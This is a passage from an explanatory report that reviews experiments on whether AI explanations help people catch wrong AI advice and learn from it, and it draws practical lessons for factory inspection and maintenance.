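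The 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested reliance directly, however, and found that written explanations did not lead people to overrule more of the wrong advice. The logic questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggest why fluent text can be risky. No automatic method could write reasonable explanations at the time, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Language models can now produce such arguments quickly. Checking one may take as long as answering the question, which gives a busy person a reason to accept it without checking it.

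Some written explanations are much easier to check. Fok and Weld contrast the film review with a factual question, such as where Einstein was born, for which the AI highlights the answer in a trusted source, so the user can check it by reading one sentence. A maintenance assistant could similarly show the measured vibration next to the paragraph of the pump manual that gives the limit. "The upper-right rim is chipped" is also easy to check, because the worker can look at the rim. But if the explanation is "The vibration pattern suggests early bearing wear", the technician still has to do most of the diagnosis.

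Letting people ask questions may also help. Fok and Weld list two experiments with long multiple-choice tasks. In one, people given a fixed written argument did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone, but in the other, people who could discuss the question with the AI did. The experiments differed in other ways, so a plant would need to test whether a conversation is worth the extra time.

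### Learning from explanations

Even if an explanation doesn't help a worker with the current decision, the worker might learn something from it that helps with the next one. Haag left out experiments that gave the explanation only after the decision, so his averages don't cover this use.

Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, tested AI explanations online with 573 people. Participants looked at ten street photographs and decided whether each came from Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer, and about half of them also saw which parts of the photograph had influenced it, such as the red bricks typical of Hamburg. The AI was right on 88% of test images.

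Explanations had no significant direct effect on people's scores overall, which averaged 5.3 out of 10. Among people who had visited Germany or Israel, those given explanations scored higher by roughly a third of one answer. People who had visited neither country found the feedback more informative with explanations, and this was linked to a very small improvement in their scores. Both differences in scores could be due to chance.

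People with less prior knowledge also felt they had learned more when they received explanations. But how much people thought they had learned was almost unrelated to how well they did. If a training manager asked trainees whether the heatmaps had taught them anything, their answers could easily be enthusiastic but misleading.

The study doesn't rule out useful learning. Ten photographs are very few, and the scores came from the same rounds as the feedback, with no later test. Participants also never saw the true city, so they sometimes learned from a wrong answer. A plant can do better by training people on boards whose condition a laboratory has confirmed, explaining each one after the trainee has judged it, and testing them a few weeks later on new boards without AI.

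### What probably applies to trained workers

Most of these experiments used online volunteers who had a few minutes' practice and little at stake. People checked less when checking took more effort, and this is the finding most likely to apply in a factory. Experts are short of time too. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

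Persuasion probably affects trained workers too, at least when the evidence is as ambiguous as the chest X-rays were for the radiologists.

The benefit of having people who are better than the AI should also carry over, but it depends on what they are checking. An inspector may be better than the model at judging cosmetic flaws and worse at finding hairline cracks. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that dividing a task between people and AI was associated with better results than having both do all of it. A plant could let the model handle the cracks and leave the cosmetic flaws to inspectors, although the evidence for dividing tasks is also only correlational.

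An average effect of 0.09 across many laboratory tasks is a good reason to doubt a supplier who promises large gains from any explanation, but it can't predict the result at a particular station. The level of difficulty at which explanations began to help people with mazes also has no obvious equivalent in a factory.

A plant can better predict whether explanations will help by running a small test with its own workers. A few inspectors could judge 40 outputs, including several known errors, half with the explanation and half without. If they take nearly as long with the explanation and find no more errors, a full trial is unlikely to show a benefit. If they are much faster but miss more errors, the explanation is probably persuading them to accept wrong outputs. A larger trial is worth running if they find more errors in the same time, or as many in much less time.
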